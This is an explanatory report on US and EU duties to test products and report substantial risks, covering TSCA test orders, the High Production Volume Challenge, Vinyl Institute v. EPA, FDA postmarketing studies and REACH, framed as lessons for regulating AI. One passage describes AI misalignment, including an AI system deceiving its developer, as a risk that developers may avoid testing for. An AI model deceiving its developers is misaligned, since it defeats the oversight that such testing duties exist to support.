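# Legal duties to test products and report substantial risk: chemicals, drugs and AI misalignment

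## Two legal duties: to test a product and to report its risks

United States law places two duties on companies whose products might harm people. A duty to test requires a company to produce new evidence about a product, usually by paying for a study. A duty to report requires it to hand over evidence of risk that it already has or later obtains. Both duties apply to industrial chemicals, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), and to medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve before a company may sell them. Congress, the agencies and the courts have decades of experience with these duties, and lawmakers can learn from it as they consider whether to make developers of artificial intelligence look for dangers in their own systems.

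### An example of each duty

In March 2022 EPA ordered seven companies to test whether long exposure to 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used to make other chemicals, harms the reproduction of birds and earthworms. As Judge Henderson (2024) recounted in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the agency had searched for studies of the chemical and of seven similar ones. It found data on short exposures in birds and soil animals, but none on long exposures, and it explained the gap in a statement of need, the written justification that must accompany a test order. The companies' trade group challenged the bird study, in which a laboratory would mix the chemical into the diet of bobwhite quail. In July 2024 the court set the order aside because EPA had relied on material that it had not made public. The order is still a clear example of a duty to test, because it required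 the companies to produce data that, as far as EPA could tell, nobody had.

The duty to report applies to information a firm already has. Section 8(e) of TSCA does not require a firm to run tests, but the firm must tell EPA when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. For example, if a paint maker commissions a routine study of a solvent and the laboratory finds tumors in rats, the paint maker must notify EPA, which allows 30 days for the notice, even though EPA never asked for the study.

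A firm that must report risks but does not have to test for them can avoid having anything to report by not testing. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes such a case. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand and include any test data it had. It could comply without running any tests, and EPA officials told GAO that companies typically ran none. EPA therefore predicted the toxicity of new chemicals using models that compared them with molecules of similar structure. EPA considered the models useful for screening, but GAO warned that they were not always accurate.

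A duty to test alone has a different weakness, because a regulator can order only the studies it thinks of. The 2022 order concerned birds and earthworms. If a worker at one of the seven companies had fallen ill, or a foreign subsidiary had found liver damage in mice, the order would not have required anyone to tell EPA. The agency also needs grounds to order a test, and the manufacturer often has the earliest signs of harm.

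### The agencies and the statutes

Drug law is stricter than chemical law from the start. A company must submit studies of a new drug to FDA before selling it, whereas under the 1976 act a chemical could reach the market untested unless EPA acted. FDA also tracks studies done after a drug is approved, and its *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* distinguishes those it requires from those it requests. A postmarketing requirement (PMR) is a study that FDA obliges the company to do, for instance to assess a possible serious risk. A postmarketing commitment (PMC) is a study that the company agrees to in writing but has no legal duty to carry out.

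Congress built up these powers in stages:

- 1976: TSCA gave EPA the power to compel tests of industrial chemicals by issuing a formal rule, and it obliged firms to report substantial risks.
- 1997: the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act made FDA publish a yearly account of how companies were progressing with studies after approval.
- 2003: the Pediatric Research Equity Act let FDA require studies of certain drugs in children.
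- 2007: the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act gave FDA specific authority to require safety studies and trials after approval.
- 2012: the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act let FDA extend the deadlines for pediatric studies.
- 2016: the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act let EPA compel tests by order, without going through a full rulemaking.
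- 2022: the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act let FDA insist that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which is approval on indirect evidence of benefit on condition that a later trial confirms it.

### Why firms test too little when left alone

A firm that studies its own product pays for the study and bears the losses if the results are bad, while other people gain much of the benefit. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), by the law professor Wendy Wagner, describes these incentives for chemicals that cause slow harms such as cancer. At the time, testing one chemical for cancer cost two to four million dollars. A clean result earned the firm little, because customers already assumed the product was safe and competitors who sold the same chemical could rely on the result without paying. A bad result made the product harder to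 sell, gave the regulator grounds to demand more tests or restrict its use, and gave people who had fallen ill evidence to use in court. Under American injury law, those people must prove that the product caused their illness, which they can seldom do if nobody has studied it, so a firm that never tested could generally escape liability. Managers also had a reason to put off testing, because they would probably have moved on by the time the harm emerged. Wagner concluded that ignorance was the rational choice, and that rules which only require disclosure can reinforce it. Her later paper, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), argues that liability law must make companies investigate what they do not know as well as disclose what they do.

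The difference between drugs and other chemicals fits her account. In figures that Wagner reprints, the National Research Council estimated in 1984 that no toxicity information existed for 25 percent of drugs and drug ingredients, for which the law required testing. The estimate was 78 percent for chemicals with a yearly output of at least a million pounds, which mostly faced no such requirement. Chemicals made in smaller amounts had been tested about as often, so firms apparently did not test more where they sold more. The comparison is rough because the committee could count only the studies it could find, and companies do not publish everything they have.

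### The High Production Volume Challenge

In 1998 EPA tried a voluntary approach on a large scale. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) had reported that the most basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce. EPA then did its own count and found no public data on basic toxicity for 43 percent of high-volume chemicals, and a full basic set for only 7 percent. The agency could legally require tests, but it had to justify each rule with formal findings about risk or exposure. GAO counted fewer than 200 chemicals for which EPA had ever required tests, out of the 62,000 in commerce when EPA's reviews began in 1979. So EPA asked for volunteers, with the Environmental Defense Fund and the trade associations of the chemical and oil industries as partners.

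The High Production Volume Challenge covered about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. EPA asked companies to "sponsor" them. A sponsor gathered and summarized the existing studies, then wrote a test plan to fill the gaps in an internationally agreed set of screening data, which included the chemical's physical properties, its fate in the environment, and its toxicity to mammals and aquatic life. EPA and the public had 120 days to comment, after which the sponsor was to run any tests still needed and submit the final data. Chemicals without a sponsor might face compulsory testing under TSCA.

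By July 2004, companies had sponsored 2,222 chemicals, 1,371 of them directly and the rest through a parallel international program, according to EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*. Companies were slower to deliver what they had promised. Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (then called Environmental Defense), measured the progress made on the original list of chemicals by July 2007 in *High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison 2007). His total for sponsored chemicals is lower than EPA's because he counted separately several hundred that were not on that list.

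| Stage reached by July 2007, in Denison's count | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| On the original list | 2,782 |
| Left for industry to sponsor, after exemptions and removals | 2,164 |
| With a sponsor | 1,899 |
| With at least an initial submission | 1,515 |
| With a final submission | 959 |

Barely half of the sponsored chemicals had final data. Denison put the deadline at the end of 2004 and EPA's 2004 timetable allowed until the end of 2005, so the rest were late by either date. EPA had only begun to check whether the final submissions were complete.

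The program's clearest success was in obtaining studies that companies already had. EPA reported that 59 percent of the existing studies it received, some 6,800 of them, had not been public before, and inferred that many sponsors had examined their chemicals' hazards without publishing the results. This complicates the view that companies chose to remain ignorant of hazards, but does not overturn it. The screening set dealt mainly with short-term toxicity, so the unpublished studies leave open whether the same companies had ever looked for harms that develop slowly.

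New testing was rare, and observers disagreed about whether that was good. Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10 percent of the data points and filled the rest with old studies or estimates from similar chemicals. Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues (2012), in *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals*, welcomed the small amount of new testing. They worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which campaigns against animal testing, and they calculated that the program used about 127,000 animals where a full set of separate tests might have used 3.5 million. They also thought the large amount of existing data suggested that EPA and the Environmental Defense Fund had overstated the original gap. Denison thought that sponsors relied too heavily on estimates. In 83 percent of the submissions that his organization or EPA reviewed, at least one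 of the two had said that more testing was or might be needed.

Which side was right depends on how good the estimates were, which neither count measures. Sponsors' responses to EPA's requests for more testing are more telling. In the test plans that Bishop and colleagues reviewed, EPA recommended 154 additional tests, of which sponsors agreed to 75 and declined 79. Sponsors also went ahead with 12 animal tests that EPA had judged unnecessary. Under the program, EPA could advise sponsors but could not require them to run or drop a study.

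EPA was slow to require testing of the chemicals that nobody sponsored. It proposed its first rule in December 2000, for 37 of them, and finished it in March 2006 for 17, one of which it later released from testing. As of July 2007, 249 of the 265 unsponsored chemicals still had no test rule. The Environmental Defense Fund noted that a later rule for 19 high-volume chemicals took two and a half years to go from proposal to final rule. A company that ignored the Challenge therefore had little reason to expect a test rule soon.

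EPA judged the voluntary phase a success. Its web page about the program, *Basic Information*, cited more than 2,200 sponsored chemicals, about 6,500 published studies and over 8,100 previously unpublished ones. Denison gave the chemical industry a D and EPA a C-minus, though he acknowledged that the program was producing public hazard data on more chemicals, in much less time, than any earlier effort. GAO had doubted in 2005 that the data would be enough for EPA to determine the chemicals' risks. EPA was counting sponsored chemicals and submitted studies, while Denison was counting finished data sets. Both counts are consistent with companies readily submitting existing studies but taking much longer to produce missing data.

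### Why the question now arises for AI

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, including by deceiving the developer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face much the same incentives as chemical makers. They pay for the testing, a bad finding can delay a product, and rivals and the public also benefit from what they learn. They also have the fullest access to their own models, so outsiders cannot easily do the testing instead. A few recent AI statutes have begun to address the problem, but a law that only required developers to report the misalignment they find would leave them free not to look for it.

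## Deciding when a product must be tested

Laws differ in what a regulator must show before it can require studies of a product. Under some, it must find that the product may be dangerous. Under others, it must show that it cannot finish an assessment without the study. TSCA has contained the first kind of trigger since 1976, and Congress added the second in 2016. A few laws, including American pediatric drug law and the European Union's chemicals regulation, need no finding because they require studies of every product of a given type or sales volume.

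### A finding of possible risk

Under section 4(a)(1) of TSCA, EPA must require testing of a chemical if it makes three findings:

- Making, distributing, processing, using or disposing of the chemical may present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment.
- Existing information and experience are not enough to determine or predict those effects.
- Testing is necessary to develop the missing information.

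The act also lets EPA require testing without a finding about risk if it finds that companies make the chemical in substantial quantities and that either much of it reaches the environment or many people come into contact with it. EPA must still find that information is lacking and that testing is necessary.

Critics objected that the risk finding was circular, because EPA needed evidence that a chemical may be dangerous before it could order tests, and most such evidence comes from tests. EPA therefore had the most difficulty requiring tests of chemicals that nobody had studied, and a company that did not study its product made a test rule less likely. GAO made a related complaint in 2005, when it reported that TSCA gave EPA the costly and slow work of obtaining data.

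In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, made it easier for EPA to require testing. Industry had challenged a test rule for 2-ethylhexanoic acid, arguing that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. The court required only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting one, and it let EPA infer that people were exposed to the chemical from how companies made and used it. But as Judge Henderson later recounted, the court also held that Congress wanted judges to examine the evidence for a test rule more closely than the evidence for most agency decisions. EPA could therefore act on a modest suspicion, provided that it documented the suspicion thoroughly.

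EPA rarely required testing. GAO counted fewer than 200 chemicals for which it did so between 1979 and 2005, or less than eight a year. EPA officials told GAO that a single test rule could take two to ten years to finish, since the agency had to propose it, take and answer comments, and prepare for a lawsuit. After 1988 this procedure probably held EPA back at least as much as the threshold for requiring tests did, though GAO's count does not show how much each contributed.

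In 2016, Congress allowed EPA to act on a risk finding by issuing an order. EPA did so in October 2024 for 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate, which companies use to make plastics, resins and textiles. The chemical is one of thousands of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), some of which break down very slowly and build up in people and animals. EPA gives its reasoning on each finding in the order, which is attached to the Fluorotelomer Consortium's *Petition for Review* (2024).

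EPA supported its finding of possible risk with evidence of hazard and exposure. Some other PFAS had damaged the livers, kidneys and immune systems of laboratory animals, and some had caused tumors. According to a summary of a 28-day study of the chemical itself, rats had enlarged livers and kidneys and moved about less. EPA's software for predicting cancer from molecular structure indicated moderate concern for people who inhaled it. Companies were making or importing between one and twenty million pounds of the chemical a year, and researchers had measured it in school uniforms, children's car seats, makeup, food wrappers and indoor air.

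EPA also used the rat study to show that information was insufficient. It had found only a summary of the study, in the European chemicals agency's public database. Without the full report and data, it could not check the quality of the work, so it declined to rely on the results to settle the suspicion they had raised. EPA dealt with the last finding, that testing was necessary, in two sentences.

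The example suggests how much the circularity matters in practice. EPA could build its case from a summary, a computer prediction and the behavior of related compounds, as the 1988 decision allows. It would have had far less evidence for a chemical with no well-studied relatives, or for a kind of harm that nobody had looked for in related compounds.

### A finding of need

Section 4(a)(2) allows EPA to require a study when it needs the information for certain tasks under the act. The most important is a risk evaluation, in which EPA decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. EPA must evaluate every chemical it designates as high priority, and it has three years to do so, with one possible six-month extension.

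EPA does not have to find that the chemical may be dangerous before it orders such a study. It has usually made that finding already, because the act defines a high-priority chemical as one that may present an unreasonable risk. Congress required the finding only once, for the chemical as a whole, so EPA can order a study of an effect for which it has no sign of harm, as long as the evaluation has to cover that effect.

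Congress attached other conditions. EPA must publish a statement of need with each order, in which it has to

- identify the need for the new information;
- describe how it used the information reasonably available to it;
- explain the basis for any test on vertebrate animals;
- explain why it chose an order over a rule or a negotiated consent agreement.

EPA must also consider the relative cost of the possible test methods and whether laboratories will be available. It generally has to start with screening tests or an assessment of existing information before moving to more advanced tests.

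The agency first used its new power on C.I. Pigment Violet 29, a purple pigment with a single American manufacturer. According to JD Supra's *EPA Issues TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*, the test results and information the manufacturer volunteered led EPA to revise how it analyzed exposure to the pigment and its health effects. EPA then ordered tests on nine high-priority chemicals in January 2021. EPA (2022) announced orders on eight in March 2022, seeking data on birds, aquatic life and consumer exposure. The two rounds came fourteen months apart, which was fast for an agency that had once spent more than five years on a rule for 17 chemicals.

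### Vinyl Institute v. EPA

The Vinyl Institute, a trade group, brought the first court case on the new standard. It concerned one of the March 2022 orders, the one for 1,1,2-trichloroethane. The main events were these:

- December 2019: EPA designates the chemical as high priority, which starts the clock on its risk evaluation.
- August 2020: EPA publishes a 119-page scope document that lists the hazards and exposures it will assess.
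- January 2021: a first order requires tests on midges, whose larvae live in sediment, and measurements of workers' exposure through the air and the skin.
- March 2022: a second order requires the earthworm and quail studies.
- May 2022: the institute asks the D.C. Circuit to review the order, and objects only to the quail study.
- June 2022: the institute tells EPA that the companies will run both studies.
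- June 2023: the deadline for the risk evaluation passes.
- July 2024: the court vacates the order.

The outcome depended mostly on which documents the court could consider. EPA wanted to defend the order with all its files, including spreadsheets of the studies it had considered, its review of non-animal methods and its cost estimates. The institute had received those files only after it sued, and it argued that EPA was giving its reasons too late. Henderson, writing for the court, agreed. An agency can defend a decision only on the grounds it gave when it made the decision, and TSCA makes no exception for test orders. EPA replied that the institute could have asked for the files earlier, but Henderson answered that EPA had a duty to justify its order in public. EPA could still rely on documents it had published, such as the scope document and the earlier order.

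With the private files excluded, EPA's account of the existing evidence was inadequate. EPA had properly explained why one study, in which researchers injected the chemical into chicken eggs in 1979, pointed to a need for data on long-term exposure. But it had listed a bird study of a similar chemical without identifying it, and had mentioned long-term data on mammals without explaining why they could not replace data on birds. An EPA official later explained in a declaration to the court that the bodies of birds and mammals differ too much. EPA argued that Congress had not required it to list every study in a statement of need, and that such a requirement would slow its work. The court agreed that EPA need not list every study, but held that it still had to assess the relevant evidence in public.

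EPA lost on animal testing for a similar reason. It had stated in the order that no computer model or other alternative could replace the quail study, but it didn't name any that it had considered. It explained in its brief to the court that one program had found no chemicals similar enough to compare, another had predicted harm to aquatic species, and a third had predicted cancer in people. The judges thought this explanation belonged in the statement of need.

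The institute also argued that EPA should have required a screening test before ordering a full study. The act refers to "screening-level tests or assessments of available information," which the institute read as requiring both. The court held that either was enough. EPA had chosen to assess the available information, but that assessment failed because of the same gaps in explanation.

EPA won the argument over its choice of an order. It had explained that an order would produce the data more quickly than a rule or a consent agreement. The institute and the American Chemistry Council, the main trade association of chemical makers, called this explanation inadequate. Two groups that oppose animal testing also argued that Congress had ranked rules first by writing "rule, order, or consent agreement." The court found no ranking in the text and accepted speed as a reason because the agency was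 behind schedule.

EPA also won on exposure, the issue that matters most for how high the testing threshold is. The institute wanted proof that birds encounter the chemical at levels that might poison them, but the court said this would reverse the burden Congress had placed on manufacturers. The 1988 test of a more-than-theoretical basis applies to the risk finding in section 4(a)(1), which EPA had not used here. It was enough that EPA had to assess risks to birds, had data on chicken embryos, and could cite U.S. Geological Survey monitoring that found the chemical in groundwater, sediment, soil and surface water. Judge Walker did not join the rulings on exposure and on the choice of an order, so each has the votes of only two of the three judges on the panel.

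EPA had estimated that the quail study would cost $288,283, but it had kept the estimate in an unpublished spreadsheet. The court found no sign, even in the private files, that EPA had considered whether laboratories would be available.

The institute also asked the court to accept a consultant's report that it had commissioned on the need for the study. The court refused because the order had given companies 30 days to submit existing studies or other scientific information, with extensions on request, and the institute had neither submitted anything nor asked for more time.

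Borst (2024), in *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders*, called the ruling a setback for EPA. It was a setback for the order itself, but the agency did better on the legal questions. EPA can order a study without proving exposure, and it can choose an order because orders are fast. Except on the availability of laboratories, the explanations the judges found missing were already in EPA's files, brief or declaration. EPA could have avoided most of the defects by publishing a few more pages in March 2022.

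### What happened after the ruling

Although the institute had challenged only the quail study, the court vacated the whole order and sent the matter back to EPA. EPA released its *Draft Risk Evaluation for 1,1,2-Trichloroethane* (2026) in July 2026. In the draft, EPA found that ten kinds of workplace use contribute significantly to an unreasonable risk to workers, according to Adhesives Mag's *EPA Advances TSCA Review of 1,1,2-Trichloroethane, Releases Draft Risk Evaluation* (2026). It found no unreasonable risk to consumers, the general population or the environment. The quail study was meant to inform the environmental finding. Under a consent decree, EPA must finish the evaluation by the end of 2026, seven years after it designated the chemical.

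Inside EPA's *EPA Test Order May Mark Path Under Novel D.C. Circuit TSCA Precedent* (2024) described EPA's next test order, on 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate, as an early sign of how the agency might meet the new standard. EPA considered data from the recipients before it issued the order, and put the data in the public docket with a written summary of the studies it had found. The Fluorotelomer Consortium, which represents companies that make and process such chemicals, still challenged the order in a petition to the D.C. Circuit in December 2024. E&E News' *EPA faces suit over ‘forever chemicals’ test order* named the five companies that had to respond, among them DuPont and its spinoff Chemours.

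In July 2026 Inside EPA reported that a court had put on hold the first known test-order case since the 2024 ruling. The report reached the public through Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C® Consortia Management Comments Quoted in Inside EPA Article* (2026), which does not name the case. It is probably the consortium's suit, because Bergeson & Campbell filed that suit and no other suit over a test order is known from those years. No court has ruled on whether the fuller explanations of October 2024 are enough. An affiliate of the firm, which manages groups of companies that test together, has argued that the other seven orders of March 2022 have defects similar to those in the vacated order. The firm has a client with an interest in that view, but EPA did issue all eight orders on the same day, before it knew what the court would demand.

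Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that EPA had issued no test orders since October 2024. The law firm considered new ones unlikely until EPA had reviewed existing studies of the chemicals it designated as high priority in December 2024. EPA had issued a rule asking companies for those studies, then postponed the deadline to May 2027. Collecting existing studies first makes sense because a court may ask whether EPA considered them, but each postponement also delays the decision on whether new tests are needed.

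EPA added 13 methods to its list of alternatives to animal testing in June 2026. The additions should spare some animals. EPA will also have to give a longer explanation whenever it orders a vertebrate study, because it will have more alternatives to rule out.

### Safety studies of approved drugs

FDA's power to require testing depends on both suspicion and need. Since 2007, section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed it to require a study of an approved drug for three purposes. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms in Conducting Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, for fiscal year 2024, lists these as assessing a known serious risk, assessing signals of a serious risk, and identifying an unexpected serious risk. The third purpose is the broadest. FDA needs data that indicate the potential for a serious risk, but those data may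 come from a chemically related drug, and the drug in question need not have harmed any patient.

Before FDA can require a study, it must determine that its existing surveillance will not be sufficient. That surveillance consists of the side-effect reports companies must submit and Sentinel, an active system that searches insurance claims and health records. Before requiring a clinical trial, FDA must also determine that a less demanding study will not be sufficient. To require a new study of a drug already on the market, it must have learned something new about the drug's safety.

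Suppose a new heart drug resembles an older one that occasionally caused liver failure. If insurance records would reveal any extra cases, FDA has to rely on them. If the records lack the needed laboratory results, FDA can require the company to follow a group of patients. It can require a trial that randomly assigns some patients to a different treatment only if such a study could not separate the drug's effect from that of the heart disease.

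Like EPA, FDA must examine the evidence it already has before it asks for more. But FDA is in a stronger position because it usually decides on such studies when it approves a drug, when it has the company's full application and the company badly wants an answer. EPA has to assemble the evidence on an old chemical from databases and scattered submissions while companies continue to sell it.

### Studies required automatically

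Under the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA), a company that seeks approval for a drug with a new active ingredient, or for a new use, dosage form, dosing schedule or route of administration, must generally study the drug in children for the same use. FDA does not have to argue that the particular drug might harm a child. Congress adopted the rule because doctors were giving children many drugs that companies had tested only in adults.

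FDA must decide on exceptions to the requirement for pediatric studies. It can waive the studies if, for instance, the disease hardly occurs in children or the studies would be impracticable, and drugs for rare diseases are largely exempt. FDA says it can also defer the studies until it has reviewed safety data from adults, and it can extend a deferral if the company asks at least 90 days before the deferral expires. These extensions make it harder to count late studies.

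Two other duties to test follow automatically from how FDA approved a drug. Accelerated approval comes with a duty to run a confirmatory trial. FDA can also approve a drug based on animal experiments where trials of effectiveness in people would be unethical or impossible, as could be the case for a nerve gas or anthrax treatment. The company must then study the drug in patients when an emergency occurs. If none does, the study can stay pending for decades without producing any data.

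The European Union applies an automatic trigger to almost its whole chemical industry. Its regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH) took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency in Helsinki, and may not sell it otherwise. The registration file, called a dossier, must contain data that increase with the tonnage:

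| Tonnes per company per year | Main additions to the data on toxicity |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Basic tests, such as skin irritation and damage to genes in cells |
| 10 or more | Short repeated dosing of animals and a screening test for effects on reproduction |
| 100 or more | A 90-day animal study and a study of harm to the developing fetus |
| 1,000 or more | Fuller studies of reproduction and, in some cases, of cancer |

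Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, so officials don't have to make the findings that occupied EPA for years, and companies can look up their obligations in advance. For the largest animal studies, however, a company must first submit a testing proposal, and the agency decides whether the study should go ahead.

REACH also allows companies to fill a gap without a new test if they can justify it, for example with data on a similar substance. Many have done so, but the agency has often found their justifications poor when checking compliance. In most of the dossiers it has examined closely, it had to ask for required information that was missing. The gaps often concerned effects on reproduction and the developing fetus, which are expensive to study. These results overstate the share of bad dossiers, because the agency tends to choose files it already doubts. But German federal authorities also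 found many dossiers that did not meet the requirements when they screened those for high-tonnage substances. The European Union has responded by raising the minimum share of dossiers the agency must check from 5 percent to 20 percent.

EPA found the 28-day rat study of 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate in the European database. Europe's automatic rule had therefore made public a result that EPA could use to establish a possible risk. But the database held only a summary of the study, so EPA ordered new tests.

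### The cost of each trigger

A trigger based on possible risk causes the longest delay before any study begins. EPA's progress under section 4(a)(1) was slow mainly because each chemical needed its own case and its own rule. Issuing an order instead of a rule is faster, but officials must still collect evidence of hazard and exposure, and a company can challenge their reasoning. Companies bear little cost unless EPA succeeds. The typical error is to miss a dangerous chemical, because chemicals that nobody has examined have the least evidence against them.

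A finding of need lets EPA act sooner and ask about harms for which it has no evidence. EPA staff must write the statement of need, and companies must pay for the studies. Bergeson & Campbell report that their affiliate considers EPA's estimates of the work involved too low. The main risk is that EPA will require an unnecessary test. In one example from the affiliate's comments, EPA required companies to measure a solvent's emissions from adhesive foam or sealants while the manufacturer was already phasing the solvent out of the product, and the companies tested some of the last batches made. Such errors are easier to correct when companies can answer an order with existing evidence. In April 2021, EPA dropped one required test of triphenyl phosphate after a company submitted a study that met the need.

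This trigger applies only to data needed for the assessment it belongs to. EPA can ask for a quail study because it has to evaluate the risk to birds. If the evaluation leaves out a kind of harm, or EPA has not given the chemical high priority, EPA has no such need to cite. How soon EPA issues an order also depends on how quickly the evaluation proceeds, and the one for 1,1,2-trichloroethane had begun more than two years before EPA asked for the data on birds.

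Automatic triggers start studies earliest and leave companies the least room to argue about whether a study is justified. They also make companies spend money and use animals to test products that may be harmless, and their value depends on how well a simple measure predicts danger. Tonnage is a crude measure, since a company can make half a tonne of a very toxic substance each year without registering it under REACH. The regulator does not have to justify each study, but it must judge waivers and check results. Under REACH, a company with a poor dossier can generally keep selling the substance while the agency asks for the missing data.

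## Writing a test order and running the study

Once EPA has made the findings the law requires, it must still specify in a test order which substance to test, which companies must pay, what experiments they must run and when each result is due. The October 2024 order on 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate, which the Fluorotelomer Consortium filed with its petition, is a useful example to follow in detail because EPA wrote it after losing the Vinyl Institute case and explained its reasoning at length.

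### One chemical tested on behalf of many

There are too many PFAS for EPA to order studies of each one. Under its National PFAS Testing Strategy, it used software to sort more than 10,000 of them by structure into nine main categories and one for the remainder. It then divided these categories into smaller groups by features such as carbon chain length. EPA says in *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* that it is starting with representatives of 24 of the smaller groups. It put 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate in a group of short-chain compounds that turn into more stable fluorinated acids, and expected the test results to improve its understanding of over a hundred PFAS with similar structures.

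This approach saves money and spares animals if the groups are sound. If two similar molecules behave differently in the body, a test that finds no harm from one would be misleading about the other. EPA treats the groups as provisional, and in the order it reserved the option to require tests on other members of the same group.

### Which companies must respond

EPA searched its database of company filings for firms linked to the chemical and sent the order to five: Chemours, Daikin America, DuPont, Innovative Chemical Technologies and Sumitomo Corporation of Americas. The order applies to any of them that made, imported or processed the chemical in the previous five years, or that intends to do so during the testing. A company that expects an order therefore cannot avoid it by leaving the market. An importer is responsible even if it never handles the chemical. EPA also holds a recipient's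 highest-level American parent company responsible. A firm that buys a recipient takes over its obligations and must notify EPA within 14 days.

EPA sometimes has to correct an order's list of recipients. In June 2022, it sent Johnson Controls an order on a PFAS in firefighting foam. That October, EPA (2022) substituted Tyco Fire Products, which had asked to take on the obligations. EPA also removed some companies from seven of the orders it had issued in 2022 for risk evaluations.

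### Cheap tests first

For each test, EPA specified a published method, mostly from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose test guidelines many countries accept, and changed it where it wanted more information. In the longest study, laboratory staff give rats or mice repeated doses and check their organs, fertility and offspring. The OECD guideline calls for dosing males for 28 days, but EPA required at least 84. EPA also required the laboratory to follow the young until 21 days after birth and to make a set of behavioral observations that the guideline leaves optional.

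TSCA generally requires EPA to begin with screening tests, so the order proceeds in tiers:

| Tier | Tests | Days allowed for the final report |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Melting point, boiling point, vapor pressure, solubility, breakdown in water, preference for fat over water, and binding to soil and sludge | 255 to 390 from the date the order takes effect |
| 1.2 | Passage through skin in the laboratory, and genetic damage in bacteria and in mammalian cells | 275 to 455 from EPA's notice to proceed |
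| 2.1 | Build-up in fish, and how rats and mice absorb and eliminate swallowed doses | 390 to 665 from EPA's notice to proceed |
| 2.2 | How one of the two species absorbs and eliminates inhaled doses, and the study of organs, fertility and offspring | 665 to 1,095 from EPA's notice to proceed |

The early results determine whether and how the laboratory runs the later tests. If the chemical breaks down quickly in water, it may disappear from a dish of cells before it can do any damage, and the test would wrongly suggest that it is harmless. Rapid breakdown might also make some tests unnecessary, if EPA can rely on data about the breakdown products. In tier 2.1 the laboratory measures how long the chemical stays in the bodies of rats and mice. It then uses only the species that retains the chemical longer for the tier 2.2 studies, so it doesn't have to run each study in both species. If that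 species takes seven days or more to eliminate half of a dose, EPA may lengthen the dosing before mating so the chemical can reach a steady level in the body.

EPA adapted the tiers to the chemical. Its *Order under Section 4 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), which it sent to 3M and Wacker that March, required tests of a related PFAS called NMeFOSE. The companies must first measure surface tension and, depending on the result, find out whether the molecules form clusters in water as soap does. They do this before testing how readily the chemical dissolves in fat compared with water, because such clusters can distort the result.

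Testing in tiers causes delay. If the five companies took all the time EPA allowed them, the last report on 6:2 fluorotelomer acrylate would arrive about six years after the order took effect, or about seven years if EPA waited for every tier 1 result before starting tier 2. Neither figure includes EPA's reviews between tiers. TSCA limits a risk evaluation to three and a half years, so a testing sequence this long could not inform an evaluation that began at the same time.

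### How a company can respond

A recipient has 30 days to tell EPA whether it makes or processes the chemical. It breaks the law if it does not reply, even if it believes the order does not apply to it. It can claim to be outside the order, but it must explain why and certify that its statement is true. A company subject to the order has three options, and it can choose different ones for different tests.

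One option for a company that receives a test order is to run the tests. Another is to submit an existing study, generally within 30 days. The company must believe EPA has not considered the study, since EPA will not reopen the order for a new argument about evidence it has already discussed. If EPA finds the study inadequate, the company has ten days to choose another option. Companies have succeeded with existing studies. According to EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders*, existing information met the need for two tests on sediment animals that EPA had ordered for tetrabromobisphenol A, a chemical used in flame retardants.

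The remaining option is an exemption, which lets a company rely on tests that another company is doing. The applicant must sign a sworn statement that it will pay a fair share of the cost. EPA's regulations for test rules, which it offers as a guide for orders, presume that each company's share of the cost matches its share of production, so a company that made 30 percent of the chemical would owe $300,000 toward $1 million of testing. If the companies cannot agree, the one that did the testing can ask EPA to set the amount, and EPA then considers market shares and the effect on competition. If nobody delivers the data, EPA can end the exemption, and the exempt company must then respond to the order again.

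### Sharing the work in a consortium

EPA encourages recipients to form a consortium, a group that commissions one set of tests and splits the cost by private agreement. Its leader must be based in the United States but need not have received the order, so a trade association can manage the laboratories and file the reports for all members.

Companies that share testing save money, but each remains individually liable. If the consortium misses a deadline, every recipient of the order is in violation unless it submits the information itself, and each further day is a separate violation. Sharing also gives rivals a reason to agree on a joint position toward EPA. The Fluorotelomer Consortium, which exists to help companies comply with such orders, also sued over this one.

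### From study plan to published report

For the first tier, EPA set out the following schedule, counted from October 13, 2024, when the order took effect:

- Day 30: companies identify themselves and submit any existing studies.
- Day 65: companies commit to testing or request an exemption.
- Day 95: companies tell EPA which laboratory will do each test and provide a quote, proposal or contract.
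- Day 125: companies submit a draft study plan.
- Day 170: EPA responds to the draft.
- Day 215: companies submit the final study plan.
- Day 260: EPA accepts or rejects the final plan.
- Days 255 to 390: companies submit the final reports.

A study plan must be detailed enough for another laboratory to repeat the work. It must identify the chemical sample, the measurement methods, the people in charge, the quality checks and the dates of each stage. EPA can send back a line-by-line list of corrections, and the companies must answer every item. They may not start a test until EPA accepts the final plan, and EPA will not count any test they start early.

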